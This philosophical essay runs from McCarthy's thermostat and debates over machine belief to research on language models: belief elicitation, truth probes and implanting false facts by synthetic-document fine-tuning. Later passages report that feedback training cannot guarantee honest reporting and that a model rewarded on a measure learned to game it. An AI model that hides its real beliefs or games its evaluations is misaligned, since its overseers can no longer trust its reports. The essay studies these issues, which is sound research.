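A knowledge base stores sentences and a Bayesian program stores or calculates credences, so anyone who can read their memory knows where to look for their beliefs. A household thermostat stores neither, but in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy held that it can believe "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK". He meant this seriously, though he also said it "partly as a provocation" to people who thought all talk of machines' beliefs sloppy.

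His thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and leaves it as it is in between. With a setting of 20 degrees, it works like this:

| Temperature | Belief | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 19 degrees or less | The room is too cold | turns the heat on |
| between 19 and 21 degrees | The room is OK | leaves the heat as it is |
| 21 degrees or more | The room is too hot | turns the heat off |

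McCarthy also ascribes to the thermostat the goal "The room should be OK", and nothing more. The thermostat has no opinion about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heat is on, and it doesn't believe that it believes anything.

Smullyan's type 1 reasoner believes every tautology but has no contingent beliefs until someone gives him a premise. By contrast, all three beliefs that McCarthy ascribes to the thermostat are contingent. It gets each of them by measuring the temperature, and it makes no inferences. If McCarthy is right, a machine can have contingent beliefs without having any logic.

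### Legitimate and useful ascriptions

McCarthy calls it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He calls it useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour or repair it. An ascription can be legitimate without being very useful. He admits that people who study thermostats don't need to mention beliefs, because they understand the mechanism. Ascribing beliefs is easiest with machines of known structure, but most useful with things whose structure we hardly know. He doubts that ascribing beliefs is ever logically required, even for humans.

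An example from McCarthy's own house shows what he means by useful. The upstairs rooms were too hot, and he reasoned that either the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed it was too cold there or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken; a controller had tried to shut off the hot water but couldn't, because a valve was stuck. McCarthy could list the possible faults, and later rule two of them out, without describing how either thermostat worked. People who maintain large computer systems reason the same way. If a user complains that the system won't run his program, perhaps the system believes he has just had his turn or has used up his quota. An engineer can often test such guesses while knowing surprisingly little about how the system works internally.

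Ascribing beliefs also lets an engineer generalise. One thermostat may use a metal strip that bends with the temperature and another may use an electronic sensor, but the same three beliefs fit both. They even fit a thermostat with cut wires to the furnace. McCarthy would still say that it knows the room is too cold, because a repairer can then infer that the thermometer works and the fault lies elsewhere.

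According to McCarthy, a thermostat that believes the room is too cold need not understand the concept "too cold", because the words belong to our language, not the thermostat's. He also doesn't think complexity is enough for belief. Cars are more complex than thermostats, but he finds it hard to ascribe beliefs to a car.

### Judging a whole assignment of beliefs

If we know how a machine works, we can write a predicate B(*s*, *p*), which means that the machine believes sentence *p* when it is in state *s*. The table for the thermostat defines such a predicate. McCarthy calls a predicate of this kind a first-order definition. It covers one machine, and it gives no reason to prefer this assignment of beliefs to another. He thought nobody could write a first-order definition for every machine in every environment.

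He therefore proposed a second-order definition, a predicate β(W, M, B) that applies to B itself. It means that B is a good notion of belief for machine M in world W. "Good" does not mean that the beliefs are true. It means that they agree with our ideas of what such a machine would believe. McCarthy lists the following criteria:

1. *Consequences.* The machine's beliefs in a given state include sufficiently obvious consequences of some of them.
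2. *Change.* Beliefs change in a reasonable way, and not too quickly, as the state changes.
3. *Consistency.* The beliefs are as consistent as possible.
4. *Rationality.* Some beliefs express goals, in the form "It would be good if ...", and the machine does what it believes will achieve them.
5. *Communication.* If the machine makes assertions, it believes them, unless we are ascribing a goal that involves lying.
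6. *Introspection.* Sometimes we will want to ascribe beliefs about the machine's own beliefs, such as that it doesn't know how to fly to Boston.
7. *Economy.* Of two assignments that account equally well for what the machine does, we prefer the one with fewer and more stable beliefs.

Economy is the reason for ascribing no beliefs to a stone, which neither changes nor behaves.

Swapping "too hot" and "too cold" in the table shows how the criteria work. The thermostat would then heat a room that it believed to be too hot, although its goal is a room that is OK, so the assignment fails on rationality. If we also change the goal, so that the thermostat wants the room not to be OK, heating a room that it believes to be too hot makes sense, but leaving an OK room alone does not. The thermostat would also conclude from a reading of 5 degrees that the room is too hot, which no one would expect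 a thermostat to believe. McCarthy remarks that beliefs and goals may need to be defined together.

Adding a belief about Waterloo to every state changes none of the predictions, so we omit it for economy. We omit "the room is too cold or it is not too cold" for the same reason, which explains why the thermostat has no beliefs in logical truths. According to McCarthy, we ascribe beliefs to express information, so an ascription must distinguish the machine's present state from its other states or from the states of other machines. Ascribing belief in a logical truth can do this for a program that has just found a proof, but not for a thermostat, which never changes how it treats such a sentence.

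The criteria can conflict. "The room is too cold" obviously implies "the room is not too hot", so the criterion about consequences favours ascribing both beliefs, while economy favours ascribing one. McCarthy can avoid the conflict here because he lets whoever ascribes the beliefs choose the language, and a language with only the three sentences cannot express the consequence. The thermostat's beliefs are consistent because it never has two of them at once. McCarthy instead says they are consistent because they are independent of one another, but they are not independent, since no room is both too hot and too cold.

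McCarthy mentions another good assignment besides the one in the table. In it, the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He isn't sure which assignment is better, but he counts a system as believing *p* only if every reasonably good assignment includes that belief. "It is 18 degrees" and "It should be 20 degrees" are not among the original three sentences, so the rule, taken literally, leaves the thermostat with no beliefs. He could reply that "the room is too cold" is an obvious consequence of the two temperatures and so belongs to both assignments. But then the thermostat has beliefs only if we credit it with a consequence, even though it does no reasoning.

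McCarthy compares ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram. We guess a cipher that turns the text into a plausible message. We can't prove that our solution is the only one, but a second solution almost never turns up unless the cryptogram is very short. He expects the same of beliefs in systems of practical interest. A device with three states resembles a very short cryptogram, which is why more than one assignment of beliefs fits it.

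The criteria must also give the right result for a program that stores sentences and reasons with them. McCarthy hoped that they would support ascribing to it belief in the sentences its designers had built in. He wrote that he would be somewhat embarrassed if an entirely different set of beliefs satisfied them equally well.

### Five theories of belief

Philosophers who disagree about the nature of belief also disagree about whether a thermostat has beliefs. A useful comparison is a theorem prover that has no sensors and has derived "it is raining" from two sentences a user typed in, "it is raining or it is cold" and "it is not cold".

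The philosopher Daniel Dennett's theory gives the most support to the claim that a thermostat has beliefs. His "intentional stance" involves treating a system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will act accordingly. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argues that any system whose behaviour one can predict reliably and "voluminously" with this strategy is a believer in the fullest sense. Its beliefs are those that the most predictive interpretation attributes to it.

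Dennett does not count a lectern as a believer, although it seems to qualify. It behaves just as it would if it believed that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. But we learn nothing new about the lectern from the strategy, because we already knew that it would stay put and chose the belief to fit. The belief is contingent, yet ascribing it is as uninformative as ascribing a tautology to a thermostat. Someone who doesn't know how thermostats work, by contrast, can use the strategy to predict when one will turn the boiler off.

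Dennett accepts that the thermostat has beliefs but finds "the room is too cold" too rich a description of them. The same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so he suggests that it believes only that some A is too F. He then imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear for reports, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably in a cold place if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also buys its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without reorganisation, until only one interpretation of its states is practicable. At that point, Dennett says, it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room.

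The intentional stance also works for the theorem prover. Dennett starts by assuming that a system believes everything its beliefs imply, and then revises downwards. This correctly predicts that the program will answer yes to "Is it raining?". For a hard theorem, the starting assumption attributes far too much to the program, and to predict its answer the user needs to know how much time and memory it has. The computer scientist Allen Newell reached a similar position from engineering practice. In *The Knowledge Level* (1981), he proposed a level of description immediately above the program that describes what a system knows, using a principle of rationality in place of the details of its data structures.

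*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* requires more than successful prediction for ascribing beliefs. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to different stimuli. "It wants food and does what it thinks will get it" unites all these cases, and no single chemical explanation does. A thermostat with one metal strip doesn't meet this condition, because the bending of the strip explains everything it does. McCarthy could answer that no single mechanism covers every kind of thermostat. That is a reason to use one description for the whole class, but it doesn't make any individual thermostat more like the animal.

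Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and feel in certain ways. In Gilbert Ryle's example from *The Concept of Mind* (1949), someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin warns other people, skates warily and shudders at the thought of an accident. The thermostat is disposed to turn on the heat, which is only one of the many dispositions that go with believing that a room is too cold. The theorem prover says that it is raining but will never take an umbrella. McCarthy objected that one mental state can stop another from showing in behaviour. For example, he may think you thick-headed but be too polite to say so. He also pointed out that a designer can usually produce the same behaviour in several ways, so behaviour alone doesn't determine which beliefs the designer built in.

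Functionalists define a belief by its causal role, which includes the inputs that produce it, the outputs it leads to and its effects on other mental states. The thermostat's cold state has a causal role, since cold air produces it and it starts the furnace, but it doesn't combine with other beliefs to produce new ones. In the theorem prover, "it is raining or it is cold" does combine with another belief, although no weather caused the program to hold it. A functionalist must decide how much of the role beliefs play in humans is necessary. Both machines have beliefs if a little is enough, but neither does if belief requires perception, inference and action together. A robot that reasons about its sensor readings comes much closer to meeting that stricter requirement.

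In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Jerry Fodor argued that to believe that it is raining is to stand in a particular relation to a sentence in one's head that means that it is raining. Many such sentences share parts, as "it is raining" and "it is raining or it is cold" share "raining". The position of a metal strip has no such parts, so on Fodor's view the thermostat has no beliefs. The theorem prover does store sentences, but storing a sentence is not enough to make it a belief. Many theorem provers use resolution, which Alan Robinson published in 1965. To prove "it is raining", such a program typically adds "it is not raining" to its premises and looks for a contradiction, so its memory temporarily contains a sentence that it is trying to refute. Fodor therefore agrees with the functionalists that one has to know how a program uses a sentence before calling the sentence a belief. He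 also has to explain what makes the word "raining" in the program's memory mean rain, when only a user's typing connects the two.

Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) explains belief without inner sentences. It treats the content of a belief as a set of possible worlds, and what a state represents depends on the conditions that normally produce it. The thermostat's cold state would represent the worlds where the room is at 19 degrees or less. Every logical truth is true at all those worlds, so the thermostat would believe every logical truth, as Davis and Morgenstern's thermometer does. McCarthy credits the thermostat with no such beliefs. His disagreement with Stalnaker is smaller than it looks, because for Stalnaker all logical truths express the same proposition, which excludes no worlds, and believing it implies nothing about what the thermostat can do.

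Stalnaker's view has more trouble with the theorem prover, which is designed to discover logical truths. If it believed the one necessary proposition all along, it seems to learn nothing from a proof. He answers that people who prove a theorem learn that a sentence expresses the necessary proposition. This new belief is contingent, since the sentence could have meant something else.

| Theory | Thermostat | Theorem prover without sensors |
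|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | a few minimal beliefs | beliefs, so far as they predict its answers |
| Dispositionalism | one of the many relevant dispositions | only the dispositions to answer and infer |
| Functionalism | has inputs and outputs but no inference | has inference but no perception or action |
| Fodor | no beliefs | stored sentences, if they have meaning and the right use |
| Stalnaker | beliefs about temperature, and trivially every logical truth | what it learns from a proof is about sentences |

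### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle called McCarthy's claim about thermostats "my all-time favourite in the literature of exaggerated claims" for computers, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints. He criticised the claim more fully in the article that introduced the Chinese Room. In that thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols, and his written answers look like a native speaker's. The man does not understand his answers, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

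Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, doesn't use this argument against the thermostat but simply asserts that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that any theory that denies this is false. He also says that a real belief must have content and conditions under which it is correct, and must be the kind of thing that could be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious. In his view, the "hunk of metal on the wall" is not a candidate for having such beliefs. He adds that if thermostats have beliefs, then so do telephones, adding machines and light switches. He argues that a science of the mind should explain how minds differ from livers and thermostats, which it couldn't do if the mind were everywhere.

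McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that he had never credited all machinery with beliefs. He held that we should ascribe beliefs to a system only when that is the best way to express what someone knows about it, and when the beliefs meet criteria like his. Thermostats sometimes qualify, as when we tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. McCarthy compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just to count sets with one member or none, but the system includes both numbers.

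This answers the complaint about telephones, but it is less successful as a defence of the thermostat. Mathematicians keep 0 because it simplifies the laws of arithmetic, but McCarthy names no law of belief that thermostats simplify. The candle suggests that the thermostat's state can be wrong, but the air around the thermostat really is hot, and the same state would be right if someone had bought the device to detect candles. Searle's explanation is that our tools are extensions of our purposes, so we naturally describe them as if they had purposes of their own. Dennett's water tank supports Searle, because what the simple thermostat's state is about depends on what we connect it to.

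Searle has another argument that applies to the improved thermostat, with its eye and its ear. He imagines the man who knows no Chinese inside a robot. Some of the man's symbols now come from a camera and others move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this and still understands nothing. Even if Searle is right about understanding, his argument may not settle whether machines can have beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that someone could hold that a robot had beliefs and desires like a dog's without understanding any language. McCarthy likewise distinguished believing that a room is too cold from understanding "too cold".

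The underlying disagreement is about what sort of fact a belief is. Searle insists that the difference between mental and non-mental systems must be intrinsic to them, since otherwise an observer could choose to treat people as mindless and hurricanes as minds. McCarthy (1983), in *Ascriptionism*, rejects this and says we should regard belief as ascribed rather than intrinsic. A child who says "Fido thinks the bone is in my left hand" has no definition of belief, but has found that talking this way makes sense of more of the dog's behaviour than a record of what the dog saw would. Dennett takes a position between the two, holding that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance but that how well it works is an objective fact.

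McCarthy also concludes that it is pedantic to look for the exact boundary of belief, and that the important cases are those where nearly everyone agrees, but the thermostat is not one of them. By his own definition, ascribing a belief is legitimate only if it expresses the same information about a machine as about a person. If we hear that a woman thinks the room is too cold, we expect her to put on a jumper, to complain, or to say so when asked, whereas we expect a thermostat only to turn on the heat. McCarthy has shown that the ascription conveys some of the same information and can help to locate a fault, but not that thermostats have beliefs in exactly the sense that people do, which is the claim Searle attacks.

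### Telling logical truths from other beliefs

McCarthy thought it especially important to avoid inconsistency in a machine's analytic beliefs, but he didn't explain how to recognise which beliefs are analytic. Analytic sentences are true because of what their words mean. They include the logical truths and, on the usual view, sentences such as "if a widow runs, a female runs".

An outsider could question the machine to find out which of its beliefs are logical. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine considered how a linguist could translate an unknown language, including its logical words. If adding a word to sentences makes speakers reject those they accepted and accept those they rejected, the word means "not". The linguist can identify "and" in a similar way. The linguist could next look for sentences that speakers accept whatever is happening around them. These include the logical truths,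 but also, in Quine's example, "There have been black dogs", since nothing speakers could see when asked would make them deny it. This test would work even less well on a theorem prover without sensors, because it accepts "it is raining" in all weathers.

Replacing the non-logical words, as Carnap did to test inferences, can separate out the logical truths. The program still accepts "it is raining or it is not raining" when any suitable word replaces "raining", but it will not accept "it is cold" in place of "it is raining". The test works if the outsider has identified the logical words and the program has time to answer. It doesn't work for the thermostat, whose states have no parts to replace. It also doesn't separate "if a widow runs, a female runs" from a firm belief about the world, such as "if a raven flies, a black bird flies", because both fail the test.

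Carnap defined the intension of a word, roughly, as the general condition that a thing must meet for a speaker to be willing to apply the word to it. Carnap (1955), in *Meaning and synonymy in natural languages*, argued that this concept has nothing especially psychological about it, since it applies even to a robot. His robot receives a word, along with an object to look at or a description of one, and answers that the word applies, that it doesn't, or that it abstains. An investigator with the robot's blueprint can calculate the answer for every possible description, including descriptions of things that don't exist. Suppose two linguists agree about every horse, but one translates a word as "horse" and the other as "horse or unicorn". The blueprint would settle their dispute even though no real animal could. Carnap considered calculating from the blueprint more powerful than observing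 behaviour, and *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* quotes his remark with approval.

Suppose the blueprint shows that the robot never applies "widow" to anything described as not female. Carnap would take this as evidence that being female is part of what "widow" means to the robot. Quine's objections to the analytic–synthetic distinction suggest another reading, on which the robot has an unshakeable belief that all widows are female. The robot would give the same answers to every description on either reading. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), Quine argued that attempts to define analyticity rely on notions that are no clearer, such as sameness of meaning. He also considered artificial languages whose rules list the analytic sentences, and objected that such a list identifies the sentences labelled "analytic" without explaining what the label means.

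The same holds for a program whose designer has put sentences in a protected file labelled "true by meaning". An outsider who reads the code learns that the program will never give them up. If the designer has put "all ravens are black" in the file, the program will protect that too. Quine's objection is weaker against the narrower category of logical truths. If the program keeps a record of its derivations, the outsider can see which ones used only the rules for "not", "and", "or" and "if", and can check those rules with truth tables. To do this, the outsider must translate the program's logical words, and has some freedom in how to translate them.

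Donald Davidson argued that this freedom has limits. His principle of charity requires an interpreter to find a speaker's beliefs mostly coherent and, by the interpreter's own standards, mostly true. Otherwise the interpreter would have no reason to think that the speaker's sounds expressed beliefs. Davidson also held that a belief gets its content from its place among many others, so nobody can believe that a gun is loaded without beliefs about what guns are. On this view, a thermostat could not have only one belief at a time. In a 1973 paper he imagined an artificial man whose physical structure we knew in every detail, and argued that this knowledge would still not let us define the man's beliefs in physical terms. McCarthy took this as an argument against first-order definitions only, since his second-order definition depends on how well a whole set of beliefs fits.

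Charity affects what an outsider could learn about a machine's logic. Suppose a program accepts "it is raining or it is not raining" but, when it is both raining and cold, rejects "if it is raining, then it is raining or it is cold". With the ordinary "or", both sentences are tautologies, so the program seems to deny a logical truth. But if its "or" means "exactly one of the two", it is right about both. A charitable interpreter will translate the word that way and find no error in the program's logic. An engineer who knows that the designer intended the ordinary "or" will call it a bug. If other parts of the program use "or" in the ordinary way, charity supports the engineer's reading, because translating "or" as "exactly one of the two" would make those parts wrong. If none do, the program's behaviour can't show that it has a false belief about logic.

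A program may accept every tautology an outsider tries and still have no beliefs about the laws of logic. McCarthy drew this distinction between using a rule and believing it in a comment on Dennett's paper *Intentional Systems* (1971). To believe modus ponens, a program would need a language that could describe sentences and a principle linking those descriptions to its own reasoning. McCarthy wrote that many problem-solving programs of the time could use modus ponens but could not reason about their own ability to use new facts.

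## Language models and the evidence that they hold beliefs

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. It can answer questions about the battle of Waterloo, which a thermostat cannot do, but it does not store a list of sentences as a knowledge base does. Carnap's investigator could calculate from a robot's blueprint how it would apply any word. A language model's developers also have its blueprint, since they can read and change every number in it, but nobody yet knows how to calculate its beliefs from those numbers. Researchers look for its beliefs in its answers and its internal states.

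### Contingent content without stored premises

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how a language model works. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers then transforms these lists, and at each layer a token can receive information from the tokens before it. The model uses the final list for the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To write text, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the input and repeats the process.

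"New Orleans is in Louisiana" is contingent, and no programmer entered it as a premise. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, list three ways in which information can reach an AI system:

1. *Pre-training.* The model predicts the next token in passages from a huge collection of text. The training program adjusts the model's parameters slightly each time, so that the token that actually came next would have been more probable.
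2. *Fine-tuning.* Developers train the model further, for example by having people rate its answers and making highly rated answers more likely.
3. *Context.* The model receives the text of the current conversation, including any instructions and documents. If a user writes "it is raining here", the model can use this for the rest of the conversation. Its parameters stay the same, so a new conversation starts without the information.

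This doesn't conflict with the proof that a machine with sound rules and no premises can derive only tautologies. Training isn't deduction, and it starts from text that people wrote about the world. The same procedure applied to different text would produce a model with different contingent content. Since the model must predict passages it has never seen, its designers' choices also influence what it learns from the text, much as a prior does.

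A trained language model is almost the reverse of Smullyan's type 1 reasoner, with a great deal of contingent content and no guarantee of logical closure. It is trained to predict text and please its raters, and it reasons correctly only as far as doing so has helped with those tasks. It may accept two sentences without accepting an obvious consequence of them. But a model that accepts a sentence in one conversation and its negation in another doesn't go on to accept every sentence, as a type 1 reasoner that accepted both would.

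The probability a language model gives the next token is a prediction about the text, not a credence. After "the moon is made of green", a model may give "cheese" a high probability because the phrase is familiar, and the same model could still correctly answer every question about the moon.

### Sixteen questions about each case

The simplest way to find out whether a model believes something is to ask it, but its answer may reflect what its developers rewarded. Friedl and colleagues imagine a program that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Its developers can't observe whether the sun was shining, so they judge its answers about sunshine by the same reports. A program that gives its own best guess and a program that says what the developers would judge to be true can therefore earn the same reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that no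 training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest program, even if the feedback is always correct.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, do not treat any single answer as the model's belief. They infer one number from some of its answers and test whether this number predicts the others. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

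- *Kidney disease.* The model reads the profile of a patient from a US health survey. The unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- *Werewolf.* In this game, players with hidden roles try to work out who the werewolves are. The model reads the transcript of a game as one player saw it. The unknown is whether a certain other player is a werewolf.
- *Social science.* The model reads a description of a survey experiment. The unknown is whether the average outcome was higher in condition A than in condition B.

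For each case, Smolin and Wilder gave the model sixteen prompts:

| Number of prompts | Task |
|---|---|
| 1 | state the probability of the event as a number |
| 1 | choose one of five answers from "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| 1 | choose which of five ranges contains the probability |
| 1 | make a decision, such as whether to screen the patient |
| 4 | make the decision, acting if the probability is at least 5, 10, 20 or 33.3 per cent |
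| 4 | accept or decline a bet that gains 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the event occurs and otherwise loses 1 |
| 4 | make the decision when missing a real case costs 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as much as a false alarm |

The last three rows present the same problems in different words. If *p* is the probability of the event, a bet that gains 4 points or loses 1 is worth taking when 4*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 20 per cent. An agent that maximises its expected points should therefore accept this bet exactly when it would act on a threshold of 20 per cent.

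Smolin and Wilder represent the model's belief about a case by a number *z* between 0 and 1. They assume that the probability it states varies around *z*, and that its chance of saying yes to a decision is given by

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(*z*), with β greater than 0.

Here logit(*x*) is the logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*), and each decision prompt has its own α and β. A higher *z* always makes "yes" more likely. Once *z* is fixed, the formula treats the sixteen answers as independent, so *z* has to account for all the correlation between them. After estimating α and β from other cases, Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* for each test case from the three probability reports and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the reports.

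They tested nine models, including Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra. For the highly capable models, the concordance index, which measures how often the predictions rank the cases correctly, was between 0.8 and 0.95. Guessing would score 0.5. The predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in these models' answers (R²). Weaker models scored much lower, and their chance of saying yes rose only weakly and erratically with *z*.

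The weaker models also treated equivalent problems differently, often needing a higher *z* to accept a bet than to act on the matching threshold. Smolin and Wilder plot this effect for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three, where it is largely absent. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Adding a second number to represent the belief did not improve the predictions for any model.

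A spreadsheet that estimated a patient's risk and compared it with each threshold would also pass the kidney test, but few people would say it believed anything about the patient. The results on transfer are harder for a spreadsheet to match. Smolin and Wilder fitted a shared version of their formula to two of the domains and used it to predict decisions in the third, sometimes with a type of prompt they had not used in the fitting. For the most capable models, the predictions were still highly accurate. To do this with spreadsheets, someone would have to build a new one for Werewolf. Dennett made a similar point about his improved thermostat, which had beliefs about a particular room only once few other interpretations would fit.

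Smolin and Wilder claim only that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting what highly capable models do. They don't try to settle which features would justify the word, and they note that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. They studied only single decisions about questions with two possible answers. They also warn against assuming that models form beliefs or respond to evidence by the same mechanisms as people.

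### Probes for truth

Other researchers look for beliefs in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They give the model true and false statements, record the activations for the last word of each, and train a small separate program, called a probe, to tell from the activations alone which statements are true. If the probe succeeds on new statements, the activations contain information that correlates with truth.

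Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported in 2023 that such probes worked well on statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes for Meta's LLaMA 30b and tested them on negations, such as "the earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes were 81 to 83 per cent accurate on scientific facts, depending on the layer, but 37 to 41 per cent accurate on the negations of those facts, which is worse than guessing. When they added the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

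If these probes had measured LLaMA's beliefs, LLaMA would have believed many sentences along with their negations. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude instead that the probes had picked up some other feature that correlated with truth in the training statements. Among the many possible features, Herrmann and Levinstein mention being true and easy to verify online, and being believed by most Westerners. A probe for either feature would score well on a list of textbook facts.

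Later probes did better. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark described directions in activation space that separate true statements from false ones. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their results with those of a program given only the wording of the statements. The probes and the program were both trained on statements about cities and the negations of those statements, then tested on negated statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The program scored 50 per cent, no better than guessing, while the probes scored 96 per cent on Llama-2-13B and 99 per cent on Llama-2-70B. This is good evidence that the activations hold more than surface cues.

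In the same comparison, probes trained on statements of the form "*x* is larger than *y*" scored 7 per cent on Llama-2-13B and 55 per cent on Llama-2-70B when they judged statements of the form "*x* is smaller than *y*". "Seven is larger than two" and "two is smaller than seven" express the same fact, so a probe that gives opposite verdicts on them is not measuring a belief about the numbers.

Probes may also work differently on logical truths than on contingent ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) mentions a recent proposal that a probe's success depends on whether the truths it is applied to are empirical, logical or fictional. If that is right, a probe that classifies "Paris is in France" as true might misclassify "it is raining or it is not raining", even if the model always answers correctly about both. Adding a premise before a statement can also change a probe's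 output. This is desirable when the premise bears on the statement, since a model given the premise "it is raining" should revise its estimate of whether the pavement is wet.

### Four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal state should meet before anyone calls it belief-like. Each is a matter of degree.

1. *Accuracy.* The state should mark mostly true sentences as true, on topics where we expect the model to be right.
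2. *Coherence.* It should mark sentences consistently, give the same verdict when someone rephrases a sentence, and extend to sentences built with "and", "or" and "not".
3. *Uniformity.* The same method of reading the state should work for cities, numbers and other subjects.
4. *Use.* The model should rely on the state in producing its output.

Under the second standard, an investigator uses logic to check whether a probe is measuring belief at all, whereas logical rules determine what Smullyan's reasoner believes. The check doesn't require knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a probe that marks both "it is even" and "it is odd" as true has failed. However, many states could pass the check. For example, a state that marked whatever most Westerners believe would also be fairly coherent.

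Use is the hardest criterion to test. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest changing the model's internal state and checking whether its output changes. Suppose a user tells a model that it is raining, that he doesn't want to get wet, and that he can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. The experimenter then shifts the model's activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end of the supposed truth direction. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the direction probably carries something that the model uses as a belief. If it still recommends the umbrella, the probe may have found information that the model never uses.

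Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they require uniformity partly for the investigator's convenience. A model could track truth differently for each subject, and it would then have beliefs in some sense, though no single probe could find them. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Marks and Tegmark's results as weak evidence that this happens, since the truth direction seems to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

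Herrmann and Levinstein prefer a standard of accuracy to one of reasonableness, because accuracy is easier to test and better explains a model's success. But a model that was trained only on false reports and learned them well would fail the accuracy standard, even though a person with the same evidence would believe the same things. They accept that reasonableness may be the better standard for models with specially prepared training data.

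### Implanting false facts

Several groups have deliberately trained models on false reports. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had language models write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took a false claim for granted. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web documents and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. One of their 24 claims was that people should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared this method with stating the claim in a persuasive prompt and with editing the parameters that seemed to store the fact.

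They then tested whether the claim affected answers to questions that did not mention it. For example, they asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models that had learned the claim from documents or from a prompt usually gave answers that fitted it, while the edited models did not. This test resembles McCarthy's criterion that a machine should believe the obvious consequences of its beliefs. But Slocum and colleagues based the documents on a long description of a world where the claim was true. That description already included some of the claim's implications, so some of the answers may repeat the documents instead of following from the claim.

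The differences were greater when Slocum and colleagues challenged the models. They told the models that their training had included something false, told them to answer from first principles, and had another model argue with them over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents mostly kept it and some tried to persuade the other model. Longer reasoning made little difference in Qwen3-32B.

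Training was less effective at instilling claims that conflict with basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. Simply saying whether the model believes the law doesn't predict both results, so one would have to specify which tasks the ascription covers.

An ordinary truth probe classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, whether the claims came from documents or a prompt. Prompted models therefore passed this test, even though they often abandoned their claims in debate. In a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, Slocum and colleagues searched for any direction in the model's activations that would separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They found one for most claims, but not for the most plausible ones,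 such as invented events dated after the model's original training data ended. They point out that a difference in the activations need not indicate disbelief, because it could come from the style of the documents. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also reports that this kind of training leaves detectable marks.

These experiments confirm that contingent beliefs depend on the training text. The same program treated either 350°F or 450°F as the normal temperature for baking a cake, depending on the text it was trained on, and its ability to reason did not prevent it from accepting the wrong figure.

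Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to get the same effect from the prompt alone. An ordinary model may use a false fact from its prompt, but it almost always mentions the prompt as the source. It seems to treat the fact as a supposition, whereas a knowledge base stores whatever is entered as true. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on documents about up to ten thousand false facts, each document preceded by the fact it assumed. They then gave the model new false facts in its prompt and counted how often it acted on them without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions the rate was 9 per cent for the original model, 65 per cent after training on a hundred facts and 86 per cent after ten thousand.

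Sutradhar and Roger also used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of a model into words. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared when the prompt contained a false fact. In the trained model, they appeared no more often for false facts than for true ones. The trained model was still easier to talk out of a false fact than a model trained on that one fact. Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean only that a model behaves as if it believes. In a further experiment, they rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt. They warn that this makes their main measure less trustworthy, because the model was learning to score well on it.

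### Inconsistent answers and improbable sums

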